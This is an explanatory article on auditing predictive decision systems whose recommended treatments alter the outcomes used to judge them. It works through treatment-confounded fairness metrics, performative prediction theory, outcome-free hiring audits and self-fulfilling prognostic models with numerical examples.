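# Auditing AI decision systems that change the outcomes they are measured on: treatment-confounded fairness metrics and performative prediction

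## How a decision system changes the outcomes used to judge it

Hospitals, courts, lenders and tax offices use predictive models to decide which cases need action. The model gives each case a score, which estimates how likely an event is, such as septic shock, a missed court date or a default. Clinicians or officials then act on the scores, or fixed rules determine the action. The model and those people or rules together form a decision system. A flag is a score above the threshold at which the system recommends action. A treatment, in the statistician's broad sense, is any action that can change how a case turns out, such as a drug, an investigation, a period in detention or a loan.

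Auditors usually check such a system by comparing its flags with the events recorded afterwards, and they count a flag with no event after it as a false alarm. This works for weather forecasts, because a forecast doesn't change the weather, but it fails when somebody acts on the flag and prevents the event. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe a hypothetical early-warning model for acute hypotension, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The model raises an alert, staff give fluids or drugs that raise the pressure, and half an hour later the patient is fine. The chart alone doesn't show whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, work through a septic shock model in the same way and conclude that the models paired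 with the most successful treatments may show the lowest accuracy once hospitals use them.

The error is a more serious problem for a fairness audit, because clinicians may treat one group of patients more often than another, and the error would then differ between the groups.

### One model, two groups

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would have the event if nobody treated them. In each group, the model flags 160 of those 200 patients and 80 of the 800 who would stay well without treatment. Clinicians then treat 75% of the flagged patients in group A and 25% in group B, chosen at random, and treat nobody else. The treatment prevents 80% of the events that treated patients would otherwise have had.

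In group A, 120 of the 160 flagged patients who would have had the event without treatment are treated, and 96 of them avoid it. That leaves 64 events among flagged patients and 40 among unflagged patients, a total of 104. In group B, only 40 of the 160 are treated and 32 avoid the event, which leaves 128 events among flagged patients and 40 among unflagged patients, a total of 168. An auditor sees the 104 and 168 events, but can't tell from the outcome column that the 96 patients saved by treatment in group A were not false alarms.

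Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model had flagged. It is 80% (160 of 200) in both groups when measured against the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment. When measured against the recorded outcomes, it is 61.5% (64 of 104) in group A and 76.2% (128 of 168) in group B. The false negative rate, the share of patients with the event whom the model missed, is 100% minus sensitivity. The model misses the same 40 patients in each group whatever the clinicians do, but successful treatment reduces the number of recorded events, so those 40 make up a larger share of them.

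Precision (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged patients who have the event. It falls from 66.7% to 26.7% in group A and 53.3% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom the model flagged. It rises from its true value of 10% (80 of 800) to 19.6% (176 of 896) in group A and 13.5% (112 of 832) in group B, because each flagged patient whose event is prevented counts as a false positive.

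| | Without treatment, both groups | Observed, group A | Observed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 200 | 104 | 168 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 61.5% | 76.2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 38.5% | 23.8% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 19.6% | 13.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Negative predictive value, in the last row, does not change because it is the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the event, and nobody treated those patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive the general result: if a model influences care only through its alerts, outcomes among patients without an alert are the same with the model as without it. This figure will shift too if staff can see the raw scores, or if they watch a patient less closely because no alert came.

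Let r be the chance that a flagged patient gets the treatment, multiplied by the treatment's success rate. In group A, r is 0.6, and in group B it is 0.2. If the true precision is p, the observed precision is p(1 − r). If the true sensitivity is s, the observed sensitivity is s(1 − r)/(1 − sr). Both fall as r rises, and a perfect treatment that reached every flagged patient would bring both to zero. Because r also depends on the success rate, two groups with the same true precision and sensitivity that get treatment equally often will still have different observed values if the treatment works better in one of them.

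An auditor who trusted the observed column would report that the model fails group A. Yet group A had 64 fewer events than group B, and group B received too little care. The observed column can also hide a real difference between the groups. Suppose the model had caught only 133 of the 200 patients at risk in group B, a true sensitivity of 66.5% against 80% in group A. With the same treatment rates, observed sensitivity would be about 61.4% in group B and 61.5% in group A. The model would pass the audit, although it missed a third of the patients at risk in group B and a fifth in group A.

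Dropping the treated patients from the audit can replace one bias with another. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that using everybody's data risks outcome bias, while using only untreated patients risks selection bias, because treatment seldom goes to people at random. In the example, dropping the treated patients makes matters worse. Group A keeps 60 flagged patients, 40 of whom have the event, and all 760 unflagged patients, 40 of whom also have it, so its measured sensitivity drops to 50%. Group B's is 75%. Precision returns to 66.7% in both groups, but only because the clinicians chose at random which flagged patients to treat. Statisticians can recover the other true figures by giving more weight to the untreated flagged patients.

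### What happens to the fairness criteria

Most definitions of group fairness ask for one of these figures to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity asks for equal sensitivity, or equivalently for equal false negative rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, puts that criterion first for models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days and for sepsis warnings, on the ground that a missed case is the main harm. Equalized odds is stricter and adds equal false positive rates. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, write the condition out in a form that amounts to

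P(flag | Y = y, group A) = P(flag | Y = y, group B), for y = 0 and y = 1,

where Y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Everything hangs on which Y the auditor puts in. With the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment, the example satisfies equalized odds exactly. With the recorded outcomes it fails by nearly 15 percentage points on sensitivity and about 6 on false positives.

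Demographic parity requires only that the model flag the same share of each group, which it does here, at 24%. Treatment cannot distort this metric because it does not use outcomes, but ignoring outcomes is also its weakness. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) states, in discussing follow-up care after hospital discharge, that equal flag rates are not a clinical fairness criterion when need differs by group.

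A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the event happens, so about 30 in 100 patients with a score of 30% should have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration* that poorly calibrated algorithms can mislead clinicians and harm patients. Suppose the model in the example gives every flagged patient a score of 66.7% and everybody else 5.3%. It is perfectly calibrated for untreated patients in both groups, but in the records it seems to overstate the risk of flagged patients, slightly in group B and greatly in group A. A developer who "corrected" group A's scores to fit the records would give flagged patients a risk of about 25%, when their risk without treatment is 66.7%. Some of them might then lose the treatment that had lowered their recorded event rate.

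Neher and Wolfson note that many fairness criteria are mathematically incompatible, and *KAISEN* reports a conflict between calibration and error-rate parity on synthetic data. The conflict arises when an imperfect model serves groups in which the event is not equally common. In the example, the untreated rate is 20% in both groups, and all the criteria above hold at once. Treatment lowers the observed rates to 10.4% and 16.8%, so no imperfect model could meet all the criteria on the recorded data. An auditor might mistake this conflict, which the clinicians' treatment produced, for the familiar trade-off between fairness criteria.

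### The outcome missing from the record

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Each patient has an untreated outcome, Y0, which would happen without treatment, and a treated outcome, Y1, which would happen with it. A record can show only one of them. For the 96 patients in group A whom treatment saved, Y0 is the event, Y1 is its absence, and the chart shows Y1. An observed metric is computed from the outcomes that occurred, while a counterfactual metric is the same measure computed from Y0. (Some fairness research uses "counterfactual" differently, for the thought experiment of giving a person another race or sex.) An observed metric is treatment-confounded when treatment has changed the outcomes of some of the cases the metric counts.

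Since Y0 is missing for every treated patient, an auditor who works from records has to infer it from untreated patients. Saria and Soleimani's lecture, *Machine Learning and Counterfactual Reasoning for "Personalized" Decision-Making in Healthcare*, lists three assumptions behind any such inference. One is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the treatment the patient got. Another is overlap, or positivity, which for Y0 means that every kind of case has some chance of going untreated. The probability that a case with given features and score receives treatment is called the propensity. Here it is 0.75 for a flagged patient in group A, 0.25 for one in group B and zero for the unflagged. Had the clinicians treated every flagged patient in group A, no record would show what happens to such a patient without treatment, however much data the auditor had.

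The remaining assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that nothing missing from the data influences both who gets treatment and who has the event. The example meets this assumption by construction, since treatment was random among the flagged patients. Real clinicians examine the patient before deciding on treatment, and may act on information that the data leave out. Saria and Soleimani illustrate the problem with a simulated population in which exercise lowers blood pressure by 0.8 units. Doctors in the simulation prescribe exercise more often to heavier people, whose blood pressure is higher to begin with, so comparing people who exercise with those who don't gives a difference of +0.29, as if exercise raised blood pressure. An analyst can correct for this by adjusting for body mass index, but if it wasn't recorded, the analyst cannot tell from the data that anything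 is wrong.

Clinical papers do not all mean the same thing by "without treatment", so they differ in their estimand, the exact quantity that an audit sets out to estimate. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a patient's risk if untreated from their risk under current care, in which some similar patients receive the treatment. Ansari and colleagues use as their reference the outcome that would have occurred without the model. This also reflects a mixture of treated and untreated patients wherever doctors used the treatment before the model was introduced. In the two-group example, the definitions coincide because nobody gets treatment without a flag. They differ in a ward that gave antibiotics for sepsis before it had software to predict it, so two competent auditors could publish different sensitivities for the same model there.

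Even a correct counterfactual metric does not measure benefit. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, show that when predictions trigger interventions, the standard metrics relate to the number of bad outcomes avoided only under certain assumptions. For example, a model can very accurately identify patients who will die with or without treatment, but treating them would prevent no deaths.

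### Two literatures on one problem

Doctors noticed this problem early. Van Geloven and colleagues trace the remark that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action" to 1987. Researchers in clinical informatics first worried about training data. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, explain that if doctors always treat a certain kind of high-risk patient in time, those patients never have the event, and a learning algorithm scores their symptoms as low-risk. This becomes dangerous when another hospital adopts the score and withholds treatment because of it. Dyagilev and Saria call this bias "treatment-related censoring" and credit Paxton and colleagues (2013). The best-known case, which van Geloven and colleagues retell, is a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death,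 probably because hospitals had treated them intensively.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem confounding medical interventions. When a deployed algorithm predicts high risk, clinicians become more likely to give preventive treatment, which changes the outcome the algorithm was predicting. The paper's motivating example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, a sepsis model whose alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, does not require researchers to say how a model's predictions and the treatments that follow might affect its later performance.

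The other literature began with economic forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces its history to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast must equal the outcome it brings about. Sociologists have their own concept of performativity, the power of a description to alter what it describes. Machine learning researchers took up the idea only in 2020, with a theory of performative prediction in which deploying a model may change people's features as well as their outcomes. Under this theory, a flag that leads to a successful treatment is a self-negating prediction, like a report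 of a clear road that draws enough drivers to block it. The clinical papers soon borrowed the word. The monitoring paper by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues had "performativity" in place of "confounding medical interventions" in its title by the time it appeared in conference proceedings in 2024.

Biostatisticians have several ways to estimate the untreated outcome and compute fairness metrics from it, but they built most of them for hospitals. An auditor needs to know whether these estimators work for any deployed decision system, including one that sends out tax inspectors or decides who waits for trial in jail, and under which conditions they fail. Estimation was easy in the two-group example because clinicians chose at random which flagged patients to treat and left some untreated in both groups. There was also only one treatment with one effect, and the model didn't change anyone's features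 or bring new people into the data. A real system may break any of these conditions, and some do so by design. For example, a bank that lends to no one below its cutoff will never learn which of those people would have repaid.

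## Performative prediction, with treatment as a special case

The theory of performative prediction can represent most of these complications because it assumes very little about how a model changes the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed it in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. In ordinary machine learning, all records come from one fixed distribution, and a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ). θ stands for the parameters that define a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that would appear after somebody deployed that model. Two sepsis models that raise alerts for different patients lead to different treatments, so D(θ) differs between them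 even in the same hospital.

The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong model θ is about a single record Z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

Because θ appears in both places, a developer can lower the performative risk either by fitting the present data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the data to a distribution where the errors are smaller, which they call steering.

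A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the candidates. A performatively stable model, θs, is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produced:

θs minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, where Z comes from D(θs).

Stability is easy to check because the data stay fixed at D(θs) while the developer compares candidates. An auditor can collect current records, fit a new model to them and see whether it does better than the deployed one. Optimality can't be checked this way because current records don't show what the data would look like under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data provide no evidence against the model, though a better one may exist.

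Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable and an optimal model with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + mX + kθX, where k is the strength of the prediction's influence on the coin. Suppose m and k are both 0.2. Without that influence, a case with X = +1 would come up heads 70% of the time, and a developer would train the model to predict 70%. Deploying the model raises the true rate to 74%. Retraining on the new data raises the prediction to 74% and the true rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, both settle at 75%, which gives the stable model, with θ = m/(1 − k). The optimal model, with θ = m/(1 − 2k), shows that the lowest attainable error doesn't guarantee calibrated scores. It predicts 83.3%, but heads come up only 76.7% of the time. Its mean squared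 error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 against 0.188, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

### When retraining reaches a stable model

Organisations usually respond to shifting data by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of that habit. In each round, the developer fits a new model to unlimited data from the last one's deployment. Whether the sequence converges depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. (The theory measures this by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the records to turn one distribution into the other.) The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The curvature, γ, is the minimum rate at which the loss bends upwards around its lowest point, so a high γ pins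 down the best-fitting model sharply. If

ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

The proof tracks how the distance between two deployed models changes in one round of retraining. If the models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd. The slopes of the average loss on the two datasets then differ by at most βεd, and the curvature of the loss keeps the two best-fitting models within βεd/γ of each other. When εβ/γ is below 1, meaning the data react weakly enough to the model, each round brings the two models closer together, and repeated retraining leads both to the same model. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models then lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

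They give counterexamples in which retraining fails once an assumption is missing, and one of them can easily be read as a treatment. In it, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. This would happen if every patient would have the event without treatment, and doctors gave a perfectly effective drug at any score of 50% or more. If a model predicts 100%, the doctors treat everyone and nobody has the event, so the retrained model predicts 0%. The doctors then stop treating, everyone has the event, and the next model predicts 100% again. No stable model exists. The performatively optimal prediction is 50%, which is neither the risk with the drug (zero) nor the risk without it (100%). Retraining fails because the outcome jumps at the cutoff, so no finite ε can bound how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. Real patients have many different scores,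 so a small change in a model moves only a few of them across the cutoff, and the data as a whole may respond more smoothly.

### When only the outcomes change

The distribution map is more general than we need to model treatment. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) defines a narrower case in which a prediction can change a person's outcome but not their features. Its example is the early-warning systems that American school districts use to find pupils at risk of not graduating. A warning may lead to extra help for a pupil, but it doesn't change the test scores already on file. Formally, the features x come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model, and the outcome occurs with probability p*(x, ŷ), a fixed function of the features and the prediction ŷ.

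This excludes some standard examples of performativity. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit applicants who changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, while their chance of repaying stayed the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes drivers who leave a concert and all follow their navigation system onto the same side road, which becomes congested. Each driver's journey time depends on what the system told the others, but p*(x, ŷ) includes only the prediction for that driver. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives clinical examples in the vocabulary of distribution shift. A triage tool that changes which patients arrive causes covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. A readmission model that prompts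 follow-up care and so keeps patients out of hospital causes concept shift, because patients with the same features now have different outcomes.

Kim and Perdomo call accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in such settings, since successful help makes a correct warning look wrong. The loss function defines what counts as success. Squared error is low when the forecast is correct, while a loss of 1 − y is low when the student graduates, whatever the forecast was. They prove that one predictor of reasonable size can guide near-optimal decisions for a collection of such aims, even contradictory ones. However, their learning algorithm needs records in which each person's prediction or action was assigned at random, which guarantees overlap.

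### Observed risk as a mixture

The function p* skips the step between prediction and outcome, where a clinician reads the score and decides what to do. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, put that step back. Let T be 1 if a person gets the treatment and 0 if not. The recorded outcome is then

Y = (1 − T) · Y0 + T · Y1.

This is the consistency assumption from the two-group example, and it also implies that treating one person doesn't alter anybody else's outcome. Let G be a person's group, X the recorded features and U everything unrecorded that influences both treatment and outcome. Together they form W. Among people with the same W, treatment is as good as random, so it is independent of Y0 and Y1. Write π(W) for the propensity, μ0(W) for the risk without treatment and μ1(W) for the risk with it. Averaging the equation over people with the same W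 gives

E[Y | W] = (1 − π(W)) · μ0(W) + π(W) · μ1(W).

The observed risk is a weighted average of the untreated and treated risks, with weights set by the propensity. Averaging over U then gives the observed risk for people with the same recorded features.

In the two-group example, flagged patients have a risk of 66.7% if untreated and 13.3% if treated. Group A's treatment propensity of 0.75 gives an observed precision of 0.25 × 66.7% + 0.75 × 13.3% = 26.7%, and group B's propensity of 0.25 gives 53.3%. The precisions differ only because the propensities do. In general, raising the propensity by Δ changes the observed risk by Δ(μ1 − μ0), so a treatment with no effect on the outcome causes no distortion.

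The observed risk can also shift when the share of treated patients stays the same. Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but half have an untreated risk of 90% and the other half 50%. A drug prevents 80% of events. If doctors treat half of the patients at random, the event rate is 42%. If they can tell at the bedside who is sicker and treat those patients, it is 34%. An auditor who looked only at the records and the treatment rate could not explain the difference.

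A hospital deploys a model to change who gets treatment, so deployment changes the weights. Doctors were already treating some patients when the hospital collected the training data, so a model trained on those records estimates the mixture under the old weights.

### Which fairness metrics move

Mishler and Dalmasso work out the consequences for each fairness criterion. Flag rates don't depend on outcomes, so a model that satisfies demographic parity in training still satisfies it after deployment to the same population.

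Positive predictive value is the average observed risk among a group's flagged members. Deployment doesn't alter who those members are, but it can alter their observed risk, and the metric moves with it. Negative predictive value moves in the same way when treatment changes for unflagged people. Error rates respond to treatment on either side of the threshold. The false negative rate, for example, is

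FNR = expected events among unflagged members / expected events among all members of the group.

Treating more flagged people shrinks only the denominator of the false negative rate, the number of people who have the event. This raised group A's rate in the two-group example. The false positive rate is calculated the same way, but among people who avoid the event. Fairness changes when these rates change by different amounts in different groups.

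Their illustration uses simulated loan applicants, and the outcome is whether an applicant becomes a homeowner within a set time. High earners make up 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. At first, lenders approve 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners, regardless of group. Without a loan, 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, which raises those figures to 97.6% and 81.1%.

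The first model predicts from income alone, so its predictive values are equal across the groups in training. After deployment, lenders raise the approval rate of group 1 applicants with a negative prediction by up to roughly 60 percentage points, as they might under an affirmative action scheme. The group's negative predictive value and accuracy fall, and the gap with group 0 widens. By the mixture formula, low earners originally become homeowners at a rate of 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 81.1% = 45.3%, so the negative predictive value is 54.7% in both groups. When lenders approve 90% of low earners in group 1, the group's rate rises to 76.0% and its negative predictive value falls to 24.0%. An auditor would conclude that the model underrates group 1, although the change came from lenders helping applicants with negative predictions. Measured against the untreated outcome, the negative predictive value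 is 70% in both groups, before and after deployment.

The second model flags applicants by a random number. It satisfies equalized odds in training because its flags are independent of both group and outcome. Lenders then approve more of the flagged applicants in group 1, raising their approval rate by up to roughly 32 percentage points. The loans turn some of these applicants into homeowners, so both error rates fall in that group, which breaks equalized odds. The model's accuracy improves even though its flags are still random.

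In both simulations, the gap between the groups grows with the model's influence on lenders. Mishler and Dalmasso chose the parameters and changed only one approval rate at a time, so the examples show that a fair model can come to look unfair in this way, but not how often this happens in real lending or how large the effect is.

### What the no-shift assumption covers

Mishler and Dalmasso's case for counterfactual metrics rests on an assumption that they call "no covariate shift", although it covers more than covariates. In the notation above, with F for the flag, it is

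P_before(G, X, F, U, Y0, Y1) = P_after(G, X, F, U, Y0, Y1).

The assumption is that deployment changes only the treatment decisions and leaves the joint distribution of group, recorded features, flags, unrecorded influences and both potential outcomes the same. Counterfactual sensitivity, precision and the other counterfactual metrics depend only on the joint distribution of G, F and Y0, so they cannot change under this assumption. It fails if applicants change their features, if different people start to apply, or if the hospital improves its basic care for everyone, because that changes Y0.

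The assumption allows clinicians to change their behaviour in any way, whereas Kim and Perdomo's model is less flexible. If nurses tire of alerts and start ignoring them, the probability p*(x, ŷ) changes for every flagged patient, even though the disease and the drug are the same. Y0, Y1 and the counterfactual metrics don't change.

A metric that stays constant may still be impossible to compute. The mixture formula holds even when U contains facts no auditor can see, such as a doctor's impression of the patient. But recovering μ0 from case records requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

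### Retraining or targeting the untreated outcome

The two lines of research lead to different remedies. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which a developer can retrain until the model is stable. Mishler and Dalmasso propose training and evaluating the model on the untreated outcome, which under their assumptions makes retraining unnecessary.

Suppose two patients, one in group A and one in group B, each have an untreated risk of 66.7%, and treatment prevents 80% of events. In group A, clinicians treat a share of patients equal to the score, so they treat 40% of those with a score of 40%. In group B, they treat a third as many at any given score. A model trained on the untreated outcome gives both patients a score of 66.7%. Retraining on recorded outcomes converges to 43.5% for the patient in group A and 56.6% for the one in group B. Each score matches the recorded event rate,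 so both are calibrated and the model is stable. But the two patients have the same need and different scores, and if the hospital offered follow-up visits to everyone above 50%, only the patient in group B would get one. A stable model's good accuracy can also hide harm to patients.

Retraining needs only fresh records, with no assumption about unmeasured confounding or overlap, and the convergence theorem allows people's features to change. It also suits some problems better, such as traffic forecasting, where a driver needs to know how long a route will take after everybody else has seen the forecast. It is less suitable for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, who needs the untreated risk, because a score that already includes the usual treatment understates that risk. Retraining is also limited for fairness audits because the theorem concerns the average loss over the whole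 population and places no limit on the difference between two groups' error rates.

### Audits that use no outcomes

Auditors can also avoid the problem by not measuring outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the calculation. The selection rate is the share of a category's applicants whom the tool moves forward, and the impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median. In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (52%), for an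 impact ratio of 0.84. American regulators often use the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results.

Treatment cannot confound an impact ratio, just as it cannot disturb demographic parity, because the ratio uses only groups and selections, and both exist before anyone starts the job. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) calls it a practical advantage that a company can compute the ratio without true labels, but warns that equal ratios don't confirm that a model evaluates qualifications accurately. Mishler and Dalmasso's random-number loan model flags about 31% of each group, so its impact ratio would be 1, although its flags carry no information about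 the applicants. Their income model gives a positive prediction to 60% of group 1 and 80% of group 0. Its ratio would be 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, even though its predictions were equally reliable for both groups in training.

In practice, the published audits have had more basic defects. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 that they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all the applicants with missing data in an audit belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Some auditors used test data instead of real applicants, and in at least one case the scores came from a random number generator. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*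 (2026), the New York State Comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective".

Another kind of audit changes a protected attribute in the input and checks whether the output changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Nobody hires or treats a fictitious candidate, so there is no later outcome for treatment to distort.

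These tests have measurement problems of their own. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) ran five models on hiring, lending and medical triage profiles under different names, and the largest effect came from a candidate's position in the list. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, found that a clinical agent based on a language model changed its own action in 8.7% of comparisons between reruns of an identical case. For a yes-or-no action, they show that the expected share of changed decisions after a swap is

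average disagreement between identical reruns + δ²,

where δ is the swap's effect on the probability of the action. Suppose a different descriptor raises the chance of admission from 50% to 60%. Identical reruns would disagree 49% of the time on average over the two versions, and the swap would produce disagreement 50% of the time. A real effect of 10 percentage points thus adds only one point to the count, and an auditor who found no excess over the rerun rate couldn't rule it out. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a paired test that keeps track of the direction of each change.

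Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that changing a descriptor tests only whether the system reacts to that piece of text. This limit applies even to a perfectly measured swap test. Suppose a developer retrains a model on the records of the two-group hospital, where heavy treatment had lowered group A's recorded risk, and leaves group membership out of the features. If most patients from group A live in certain postcodes, the model can still learn to give those postcodes lower scores. Changing a patient's recorded group would not change the score, so the model would pass the test while underestimating the untreated risk of most patients in group A.

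## Why good accuracy after deployment can accompany harm

In the two-group hospital, an effective treatment made an accurate model look inaccurate. If a prediction instead leads doctors to withhold an effective treatment, the patients do badly, as predicted, and the model looks accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove under what conditions this happens in a simple setting.

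In the motivating example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the centre decides to treat only patients with better predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

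Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. In the fast-growing group, 50% survive six months if treated and 20% if untreated. In the slow-growing group, 70% survive either way. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking. When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (100% minus the false positive rate).

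Before deployment, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones, giving an AUC of 0.60. After deployment, 70 of the 90 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 110 patients who died had fast-growing ones, giving an AUC of 0.75. The model appears more accurate, even though 30 more patients died within six months. If the centre had instead treated only the fast-growing tumours, it would have spared 100 patients the side effects without reducing survival, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

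Doctors do ration treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that withholds venovenous ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10%. These include some stem-cell transplant recipients, whose survival then gets worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* of April 2025, Ian Simpson of the University of Edinburgh said that the NHS did not yet use outcome prediction models widely.

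### When a rise in the AUC signals harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the earlier policy. Their proofs assume a single binary feature, such as fast or slow growth, and a binary treatment and outcome. They also assume that the mix of patients stays the same, that the earlier policy treated either everyone or no one, and that the new policy treats one of the two groups, so treatment changes for only one group.

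Let a be the event rate in the group with the higher score, b the rate in the other group, q the higher-scoring group's share of patients, and P the overall event rate. The average of sensitivity and specificity then works out at

AUC = ½ + q(1 − q)(a − b) / (2P(1 − P)).

P changes with a and b, but the proof shows that sensitivity and specificity both rise whenever a rises or b falls. So the AUC rises if the patients expected to do well do even better, or if those expected to do badly do even worse. An auditor who knows the earlier policy can work out which group's treatment changed, and therefore which of the two happened.

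| Earlier policy | New policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat those expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case is in the first row. A new early-warning system usually resembles the last row, where a fall in the AUC is a good sign. If the cancer centre had started by treating no one and then used the model to treat the patients most likely to die, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would have risen from 20% to 50%, and the AUC would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew the model because its accuracy fell would undo the benefit.

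After deployment, the AUC stays the same or rises if treatment never makes the predicted event less likely, and it falls if treatment makes the event less likely in both groups. Neither result depends on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a good validation study doesn't protect against harm.

To find out whether harmful self-fulfilling models require extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes over a grid of settings, which their 2023 preprint lists in full. They varied the size of the groups, the earlier policy, and the effects of the feature and the treatment, keeping the odds ratios for these effects between 0.4 and 2.5. The invented radiotherapy figures imply an odds ratio of 4, stronger than any single effect in the grid. The AUC held or rose in all 1,560 settings where treatment made the event more likely in both groups, and fell in all 1,508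 where treatment made it less likely in both. Where treatment had opposite effects in the two groups, a case the proofs don't cover, the AUC held or rose in 244 of 764 settings. Harmful models remained when the researchers kept only treatments that help on average, and some of these models gained more than 0.1 in AUC. The counts depend on the chosen grid, so they don't show how common such models are in hospitals.

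### Calibration before and after deployment

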